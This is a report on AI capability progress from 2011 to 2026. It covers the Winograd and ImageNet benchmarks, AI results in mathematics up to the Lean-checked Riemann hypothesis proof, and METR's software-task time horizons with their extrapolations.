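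The test also covered only a small part of common sense. It had few questions about what people believe about each other's beliefs, or about practical crafts such as knitting. Models that chose the right noun often could not choose the right explanation for it. The designers considered asking for explanations but left them out because nobody could grade them automatically.

Several people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the test would lead clever engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. That April the researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student would solve the test. Vid Kocijan, lead author of the 2022 account, was a graduate student when he achieved the 72.5 percent score.

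Kocijan and colleagues went further and doubted that success on the trophy sentence was necessarily progress towards common sense. That now looks too pessimistic. Developers later built much larger models of the same kind, which could answer open-ended questions, explain their answers and write programs. The 2019 scores were an early sign of a method that would make machines much more capable, though they did not show that machines had common sense.

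### ImageNet and the 2012 neural network

Image recognition has a longer series of scores. Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and their colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, and it grew to more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories. Li and Deng (2017) recall in *Where have we been?* that one person checking two candidate pictures a second, without a break, would have taken 19 years to check them all, so they paid some 49,000 people over the internet to do it.

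From 2010 they ran a yearly contest with 1.2 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and it made an error if none of them was right. The winning error rates, most of which come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, fell as follows:

| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Features designed by hand | 28.2% |
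| 2011 | Features designed by hand | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

The improvement in 2012 was about four times as large as the one in 2011, and it came from a single team. The runner-up used the older methods and had an error rate of 26.2 percent, no better than the 2011 winner.

With those methods, researchers decided in advance what a program should measure, such as the direction of the edges in each part of the picture. They used training only for the last step, which turned the measurements into a label. AlexNet's training adjusted every step at once, so the network's errors determined which features it measured. It had eight layers and about 60 million weights. The early layers applied the same small group of weights across the whole picture, so the network could detect a pattern anywhere if it could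 detect it in one corner.

This design and backpropagation were both more than twenty years old, but earlier researchers had neither a million labelled pictures nor graphics cards fast enough to train such a network in under a week. AlexNet's designers also used a simpler kind of unit that trained several times faster, and switched off random units during training to stop the network from just memorising the examples. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), deep learning has dominated the rankings ever since.

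The organisers had hoped for a breakthrough in recognising objects, but their closing slides listed the return of neural networks among the unexpected outcomes. They had also arranged the categories in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a type of working dog, which is a type of dog, which is a type of carnivore. They expected this to help machines, but few researchers used it.

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94 percent on ImageNet, just below the 5.1 percent usually given for people. That human figure came from one trained volunteer, Karpathy. A second volunteer made errors on 12.0 percent of the pictures, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest. The volunteers mostly made errors on fine distinctions, such as between the 120 breeds of dog, and on categories they had forgotten were on the list.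 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the Microsoft team's paper, cautions that the result does not mean machines recognise objects better than people in general.

In 2019 researchers at Berkeley gathered new test pictures, following the organisers' original procedure as closely as they could. The first-guess accuracy of existing programs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. The contest had ended two years earlier because the remaining errors were too few to be worth competing over.

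### Karpathy's photograph

Karpathy published his post in the same month that AlexNet's result came out. He mentioned ImageNet only as an example of how little researchers were asking of machines, since a program had to produce just one label for a whole picture. To get the joke about Obama and the scale, he wrote, a machine would have to recognise the people, the mirrors and the president, and also:

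- find the scale, which covers only a few pale pixels, from the man's pose and from how people use scales;
- work out in three dimensions that Obama's foot is resting on it;
- know that pressing on a scale raises the reading;
- realise that the man can't see the foot and probably can't feel it;
- know that people are self-conscious about their weight, and predict his confusion when he reads the number;
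- understand that the people behind him are laughing at a confusion that hasn't happened yet;
- appreciate that the prank is funnier because a president is playing it.

Even people get some of this wrong. Karpathy thought the picture showed a hallway, but Eversberg says it was a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas.

Karpathy found existing research "specific, disconnected", and only half working. He couldn't see how anyone would write a program to make such inferences, or even collect the data to support them. He thought too many pieces were missing for much more data and a clever learning algorithm to be enough. He suspected that a machine would need a body, years of experience of the world, and a way of learning that he could "barely even imagine".

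Five years later the problem still looked distant. The ImageNet organisers' closing slides showed a very similar scene under the heading "What Lies Ahead", with labels for the man who wants to weigh himself, the man who wants to play a prank and the people laughing.

In March 2023 Karpathy, who had recently rejoined OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the company had tried GPT-4 on his photograph and the model had solved it. He had hardly believed this possible, and he worried that his own post, or something based on it, might have been in the training data. In that case GPT-4 could have been repeating his explanation, so the photograph is no longer a clean test. But models now routinely explain what is happening in photographs that people have just taken, and why it is funny. Those photographs cannot have been in the training data.

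A model of this kind typically cuts the picture into small squares, and a neural network turns each square into a list of numbers in the form the language model uses for words. Developers train the combined system on huge numbers of pictures with accompanying text. The model can then use what it has learned from text about scales, presidents and embarrassment to interpret a picture.

### Results and failures since 2023

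Harder tests replaced ImageNet. One of them, MMMU, consists of about 11,500 college-level questions that depend on charts, diagrams, medical scans and other images. OpenAI's first widely available model with vision scored about 56 percent in late 2023, and GPT-5 scored 84 percent in August 2025. Human experts scored between 76 and 89 percent.

The failures that remained were often in tasks that people find easy. In September 2025, the ClockBench benchmark tested how well eleven leading models could read the time from pictures of analog clocks. People got 89 percent right and the best model got 13 percent. Models also had trouble drawing clocks. In 2025, a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten noted that OpenAI's image generator tended to set every watch to ten past ten, whatever time he asked for. Most watches in advertisements show that time, so the training pictures are the likely cause.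 Such gaps can close quickly, so a result from 2025 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

The same discussion includes an exchange with Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks who also co-wrote the account of the Winograd test's defeat. In 2022 he had complained that image generators could not draw a horse riding an astronaut, or a stack of coloured blocks in the right order. The commenter tried slightly altered versions of both, with a cowboy in place of the astronaut, and got good pictures. Marcus replied that published examples are a poor test of general ability, because developers can train on them. That is a real problem, but it explains less of the generators' success when the examples have been changed.

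Marcus also said that nobody had met a challenge he set in 2014, to build a program that could watch any television programme or video and answer questions about it. Other readers pointed out that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini model about a video. None of them had figures for its accuracy, and one noted that a model working from a transcript would miss anything that only the acting conveys.

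By then, the more serious failures in language were false statements in fluent prose, such as the invented citations that researchers had to remove from the 2026 RAND report. Short questions with one right answer no longer distinguish well between the best models, and researchers increasingly measure the length of the tasks models can finish.

### One method instead of many

The experts of 2011 and 2012 correctly described what machines could not do, but they wrongly expected each missing ability to need its own solution. Ferrucci's team wrote a separate program for each kind of evidence, Levesque and his colleagues expected someone to formalise common sense subject by subject, and Karpathy thought many crucial pieces were missing.

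Most of the abilities on Karpathy's list arrived together, without anyone writing a program about scales or practical jokes. People have written a great deal about both, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn some of what they know. Models needed several inventions after 2012, including the transformer, further training to follow instructions, and ways to combine pictures with text, but each was a general method that improved many abilities at once. Karpathy was right that finding suitable training data would be a central problem, though he did not expect so much of it to be on the web already.

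A long list of things machines cannot do is therefore weak evidence that human-level intelligence is far away. But the same methods may not supply what is still missing. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), Karpathy called the remaining problems solvable but difficult, and guessed that they would take about another decade.

The three cases also suggest judging a new success by how much work it takes to apply the machine's method to something else. Watson, AlexNet and the language models of 2019 all did well on tests that had seemed to require understanding, but each could do less than its score suggested. They differed in how easily their methods could be adapted. When IBM tried Watson's software on another set of factual questions in 2008, it got about 35 percent right, and engineers had to add specialised parts to bring it above 60 percent. Doctors then spent years teaching it about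 cancer. Researchers could retrain networks like AlexNet to find tumours or pedestrians by giving them new pictures, with few changes to the program. By 2020, GPT-3 could attempt a new task after reading a few examples of it.

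## Mathematics, from school problems to open problems

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, concerns an infinite set of numbers called the zeros of the zeta function. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon had used computers to confirm it for the first ten trillion zeros. Checking zeros this way could only ever disprove the hypothesis, by finding an exception. A mathematician working with a language model proved it in November 2026.

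### Computers in mathematics around 2011

In 2011, most mathematicians used computers to calculate. A few also used them to check proofs, with programs called proof assistants. The mathematician writes each step in a formal language, and the program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The steps have to be tiny, so long proofs took years to check. Georges Gonthier and his colleagues spent six years on the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which fills 255 pages in the original 1963 paper, and finished in September 2012 with about 170,000 lines of code. Thomas Hales expected to need 20 person-years to do the same for his proof about the densest way to stack balls.

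Computers also found a few proofs unaided. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, after running for eight days. It derived consequences from a handful of axioms until it reached the one that completed the proof. But if there are ten possible moves at each step, there are 10^20 possible proofs of 20 steps, so the approach worked only for short arguments in narrow areas.

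In 2000, the mathematician Timothy Gowers made the unusually bold prediction that computers would transform research in pure mathematics over the next century.

### The MATH forecasting contest

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Each problem has a single final answer that a program can check. The best language model they tested scored 6.9 percent. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent.

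Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones. The researchers extended that trend and calculated that a model would need about 10^35 weights to score 40 percent. They concluded that developers would need new methods.

That summer Steinhardt paid for a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores for the next four years. They expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the second figure was surprisingly high. But at the end of June 2022 Google published results for its model Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent. Minerva had 5.4×10^11 weights, so the extrapolation from model size was wrong by a factor of more than 10^23.

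Google built Minerva by further training an existing language model on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its working before giving an answer. For each problem, Google collected 64 answers and submitted the most common one, which helps because correct solutions agree with each other more often than mistaken ones do. With only one attempt per problem, Minerva scored 33.6 percent, still more than two and a half times the forecast.

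None of this required a much larger model than those of 2021. The early scores were low partly because hardly anyone had tried to build a language model that was good at mathematics, so a trend fitted to them is weak evidence of what a serious attempt can achieve. The same forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics but overestimated progress on making image classifiers resistant to deliberately misleading pictures. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 scored 94.8 percent on MATH, which left little room for improvement on the benchmark.

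### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, and they must write full proofs. In late 2021 and early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating whether AI would improve gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden leaps, and they looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. They settled on whether an AI system would win gold by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a similar event an 8.6 percent chance, and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave it 2.3 percent.

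In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. They solved a problem that only five contestants had solved. But people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the time limit. Both scored 35 points, enough for gold. The Olympiad's own markers graded Google's solutions, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025. That did not happen that summer, because both models failed the sixth problem. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also took top honours in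 international programming contests that year.

One event can't show that an 8 percent forecast was wrong, since events with that probability should happen about one time in twelve. It favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of 2 (16/8), and over the superforecasters' by about 7. Still, less than four years before it happened, all of these forecasters thought gold by 2025 was unlikely.

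### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark, which it hoped would last for years. Mathematicians wrote new problems whose answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check and that are almost impossible to guess. When the benchmark appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of problems that could take specialists weeks, and the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4. It also solved the last problem in the tier that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated that month.

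OpenAI paid for the benchmark and received many of the problems and answers, so its models' scores deserve some suspicion. Open problems are a better test because they have no known answers that could have leaked.

### Open problems in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had posed the question in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, Gowers noted that the model had used difficult mathematics developed by people, but thought no person should get credit for the solution.

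In September an internal OpenAI system produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The announcement led to a dispute over credit. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). On 26 October it announced three more, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how slow certain calculations must be. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

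A company's list of successes doesn't show how many problems its models tried and failed to solve. Until November, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to suit it.

### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

One of the October results concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Their calculations agree with experiments, but nobody had shown that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Showing this is half of one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. That half was still open in late November.

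OpenAI's model produced an ordinary written argument and a formal proof in Lean, the proof assistant that most mathematicians now use. Five physicists and mathematicians, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, then examined the proof. The computer checks each step, so they did not have to look for faulty ones. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. A formal proof can be flawless and still prove something weaker if its definitions don't match what physicists mean by the same words, so the group compared the definitions in the code with the standard ones.

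The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the construction relies on. So the model completed a proof that physicists had sought for decades, but it built on their work, and experts had to establish what the proof meant.

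### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by themselves and 1. They become rarer among larger numbers, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any size. If *P*(*x*) is the true number up to *x* and Li(*x*) is the estimate, the Riemann hypothesis implies that for all but small *x*

|*P*(*x*) − Li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

When *x* is a trillion, the right-hand side is about 1.1 million. There are 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays this small relative to *x* however far one counts. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) states that no better control of the error is possible.

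Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. In May 2026 *Scientific American* published Howlett's *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (2026). In August Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* corrected a rumour in the same magazine, reporting that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the date predicted on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the announcement. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

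On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. His note describes how they divided the work. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system long ago, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary argument for part of that version. Stepanov's method uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, which one can detect by differentiating them. Ordinary whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method had no obvious counterpart for them.

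Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. Claude then proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift serving the same purpose as one repeated zero. To study the primes up to *X*, it suggested a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such surprises, and that "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled near that finish line". His timeline covers less than six weeks, from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November, though he and Claude had worked together for months.

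This account comes from one person, who works for the company that makes Claude. But Quanta Magazine also judged that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Claude did more than carry out calculations for Alpöge, but it did not produce the proof alone.

He published no readable proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that his attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He instead released 17 million lines of Lean, a hundred times as many as Gonthier's team wrote in six years. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

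It took volunteers about a day to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they confirmed:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same raw proof.
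3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one, as two independent comparison programs agreed.
4. The raw proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The proof is therefore correct, but hardly anyone understands it. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks extracting the ideas will take years.

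### Training on answers that a computer can check

Language models improved so quickly at mathematics mainly because a computer can check whether they have succeeded. A model trained only to predict text imitates what people have written, including their mistakes. With reinforcement learning, it can also learn from its own attempts. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable.

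One common method compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gets 4 right, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average, so training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt. Each wrong attempt is 0.25 below, so training lowers its probability by a smaller amount. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that are hard for the model but that it sometimes solves, and they move on to harder ones as it improves.

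OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known product of this approach. Models trained this way are called reasoning models because they write out long chains of working before they answer. They don't need human-written examples of that working to copy. A model can learn to try a different approach or correct an earlier error because doing so leads to more right answers.

Checking only the final answer can miss a wrong argument that happens to give the right number. A formal proof avoids this problem because the checker examines every step. AlphaProof trained with such checks on millions of problems in Lean, most of which another model had translated from ordinary language.

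Automatic checking also helps after training. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. The checker picks out the proof that works, which somebody would otherwise have to find by reading hundreds of plausible failures.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, including an index of mathematics benchmarks, and tested how well each curve predicted later scores. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures, including mathematics. The best description was a jump when reasoning models appeared, after which those models improved two to three times as fast as others. Models also began using more computation per answer at about the same time, so the analysis can't separate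 the effect of that computation from the effect of the new training.

Progress on the fourth measure did not speed up. This measure tests whether models can write small machine-learning programs in five attempts without other tools. A computer scores those programs too, so automatic scoring alone does not guarantee fast progress. Developers had also prioritized mathematics and programming, and had not trained their models much for conditions like these. However, this measure had only about a year of earlier data, and a change could have gone undetected.

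### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics at every level, from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis. Most extended a trend from before developers had found the method that worked or had made much effort. For this field, at least, step 3 of the argument from recent progress, that the change will continue, was too modest.

Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis deserves particular weight because people had named it for decades beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. This counters the suspicion that companies were choosing problems to suit their models. He also expects the same methods to work for anything with a definite test, including improvements to AI itself.

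Forecasters can also overreact. One betting market asked whether someone would settle P versus NP, another of the Clay problems, before 2028. In the week after the proof, the market's odds rose from 5 percent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent was too low but called the jump an overreaction. One success on a different problem gives forecasters little evidence about whether P versus NP is far harder than the Riemann hypothesis.

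### Choosing problems and building theories

People posed all of these problems. Riemann, Erdős and the physicists who developed Yang–Mills theory found questions precise enough to answer and deep enough to be worth the effort. Finding such questions is a large part of a mathematician's job. Anthropic (2026) argued in a February research roundup that tests of AI would have to move from solving problems to deciding which problems to solve.

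Mathematicians also build theories by inventing definitions that make many separate facts easier to prove and understand. No program can check whether a definition is fruitful the way Lean checks a proof, and it may take decades to find out. But a computer can measure whether a new definition shortens the proofs of known theorems, and a developer could reward a model for that, so the obstacle may be smaller than it looks. The 17 million lines may even contain new theory already, but someone would have to extract it before anyone could judge it.

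Outside mathematics, checking an idea often means waiting for real-world results. OpenAI and its partners used thousands of agents to analyse data from millions of mouse brain cells, and the agents took 32 minutes to suggest how certain genes might affect the cells. Newsroom America describes the suggestions as possible mechanisms for scientists to test. Those tests need laboratories and living cells, so a model that proposes ideas in biology gets far less feedback to learn from than one that proves theorems. Models are also weaker at software work whose success is hard to score.

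## The length of software tasks that AI can complete

Programming tools in 2011 could complete a half-typed name or point out a missing bracket, but none could read a bug report and fix the bug. AI agents now do this routinely. The usual measure of their progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Many forecasts of human-level machine intelligence extrapolate the trend in this measure.

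### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first collection had 170, from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task was to pick out the script from four file names. A nine-minute one was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one was to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.
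2. Time skilled people on them. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks METR had no timings and used estimates.
3. Run each model on each task about eight times, as an agent with tools, and let a program score the results as success or failure.
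4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. Read off the length at which the curve passes 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter standard.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, so *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 percent ones, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80 percent of 12-minute tasks, 36 percent of two-hour tasks and 12 percent of ten-hour tasks. The same curve puts its 99 percent horizon at 17 seconds, though METR doesn't report such figures because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

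The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50 percent horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Each task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

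### From two seconds to 27 hours

Most of the horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. The GPT-2 horizon comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the Claude Opus 4.6 horizon comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR measured the last horizon on new and harder tasks, and it is reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

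| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
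| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public model in METR's update | by November 2026 | 27 hours | |

Kwa and colleagues found that the record horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, and they suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. The January revision supported this suspicion, with a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 110 days, about twice as fast as the original trend but no faster than the January estimate for the period since 2024.

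The record covers less than eight of the fifteen years since 2011, because no earlier program could attempt the tasks. If the seven-month trend had held before 2019, the best program of early 2011 would have had a horizon of about 0.15 milliseconds, which is shorter than any task a person does. Because the trend covers only language models, it doesn't show what happens when one method stops producing gains and researchers have to find another. The faster rate is based on only about three years of data.

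Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that tasks get harder for machines at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The record time horizon rose through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every six months. Over the next nine months it doubled about every four months, although each doubling was harder. The easier range therefore does not explain the recent speed-up, and progress may have sped up by more than the doubling times show.

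### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover only software and related research, while the Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, like the one Ho, Denain and colleagues used to measure algorithmic progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more able than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 20-point difference also does not correspond to any particular amount of work.

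The index sped up at about the same time as the horizons. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, including these two. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a similar speed-up. But several other accelerating curves predicted later scores about as well as a curve with a single change of pace, so Epoch AI could not determine a rate to extrapolate. The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on answers that a computer checks.

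Progress may have sped up a second time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier rate came from a period that began in March 2024, so it already included most of the progress from reasoning models.

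This second change is clear only when the unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Extending the trend to a year of work

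A working year is about 2,000 hours, or about 74 times a horizon of 27 hours. The horizon would have to double about 6.2 times to reach that length, since 2^6.2 is about 74. That would take about 22 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and about 43 months if it doubles every seven.

| Length of task | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, a working month | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
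| 2,000 hours, a working year | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | summer 2030 |

These dates are for tasks that AI completes 50 percent of the time. If the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time are still only a fifth as long, reaching the same lengths at 80 percent will take another 2.3 doublings, which adds eight months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach month-long horizons between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slow rate now gives a date just before mid-2028.

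METR will have trouble checking the forecast for year-long tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 2,000 hours would require 200,000 hours, or a hundred working years. METR already had this problem with much shorter tasks: its January collection had 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, and it had timed people on only five of them. By May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks it added by November extended the range, but 2,000 hours is still far longer than anything people have timed.

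### How earlier extrapolations did

The first published trend, a doubling every seven months, was too slow. Starting from one hour in March 2025, it gives about seven hours for November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found. The four-month doubling time that METR had suggested for 2024 gives 32 hours, which is close. In this case, a forecast based on a year of recent data would have been more accurate than one based on all six years.

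Progress was slower than some forecasts, though. ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting eight-hour horizons by August 2025, as developers trained models on far more programming tasks with checkable answers. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without the large jump that those arguments suggested.

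In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably. Cotra then thought it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The two METR figures are not strictly comparable because the new tasks were harder, and the companies have better unreleased models. Even so, a single estimate with such a wide range was weak grounds for a large revision.

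### How long the tasks take people

The scale depends on the human timings, and Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too poor to support any conclusion. METR had about three successful timings for each task longer than a minute. It found most of the people it timed through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most of them could not expect to win. They had little experience with the programs they worked on. When METR gave its contractors some real problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained that software.

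METR largely accepts the point about experience. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelance contractor, who has to learn how things work before starting. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced engineer does in a day.

Such errors need not affect the trend. If experienced engineers needed a fifth of the time on every task, every horizon would shrink to a fifth, but the doubling time would stay the same. A year-long horizon would come 2.3 doubling times later. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't the same for every task, because specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If a tenfold difference in METR's timings were really only fivefold, the doubling time would be longer by a factor of 1/log₁₀ 5, or about 1.4, and 3.6 months would become about five.

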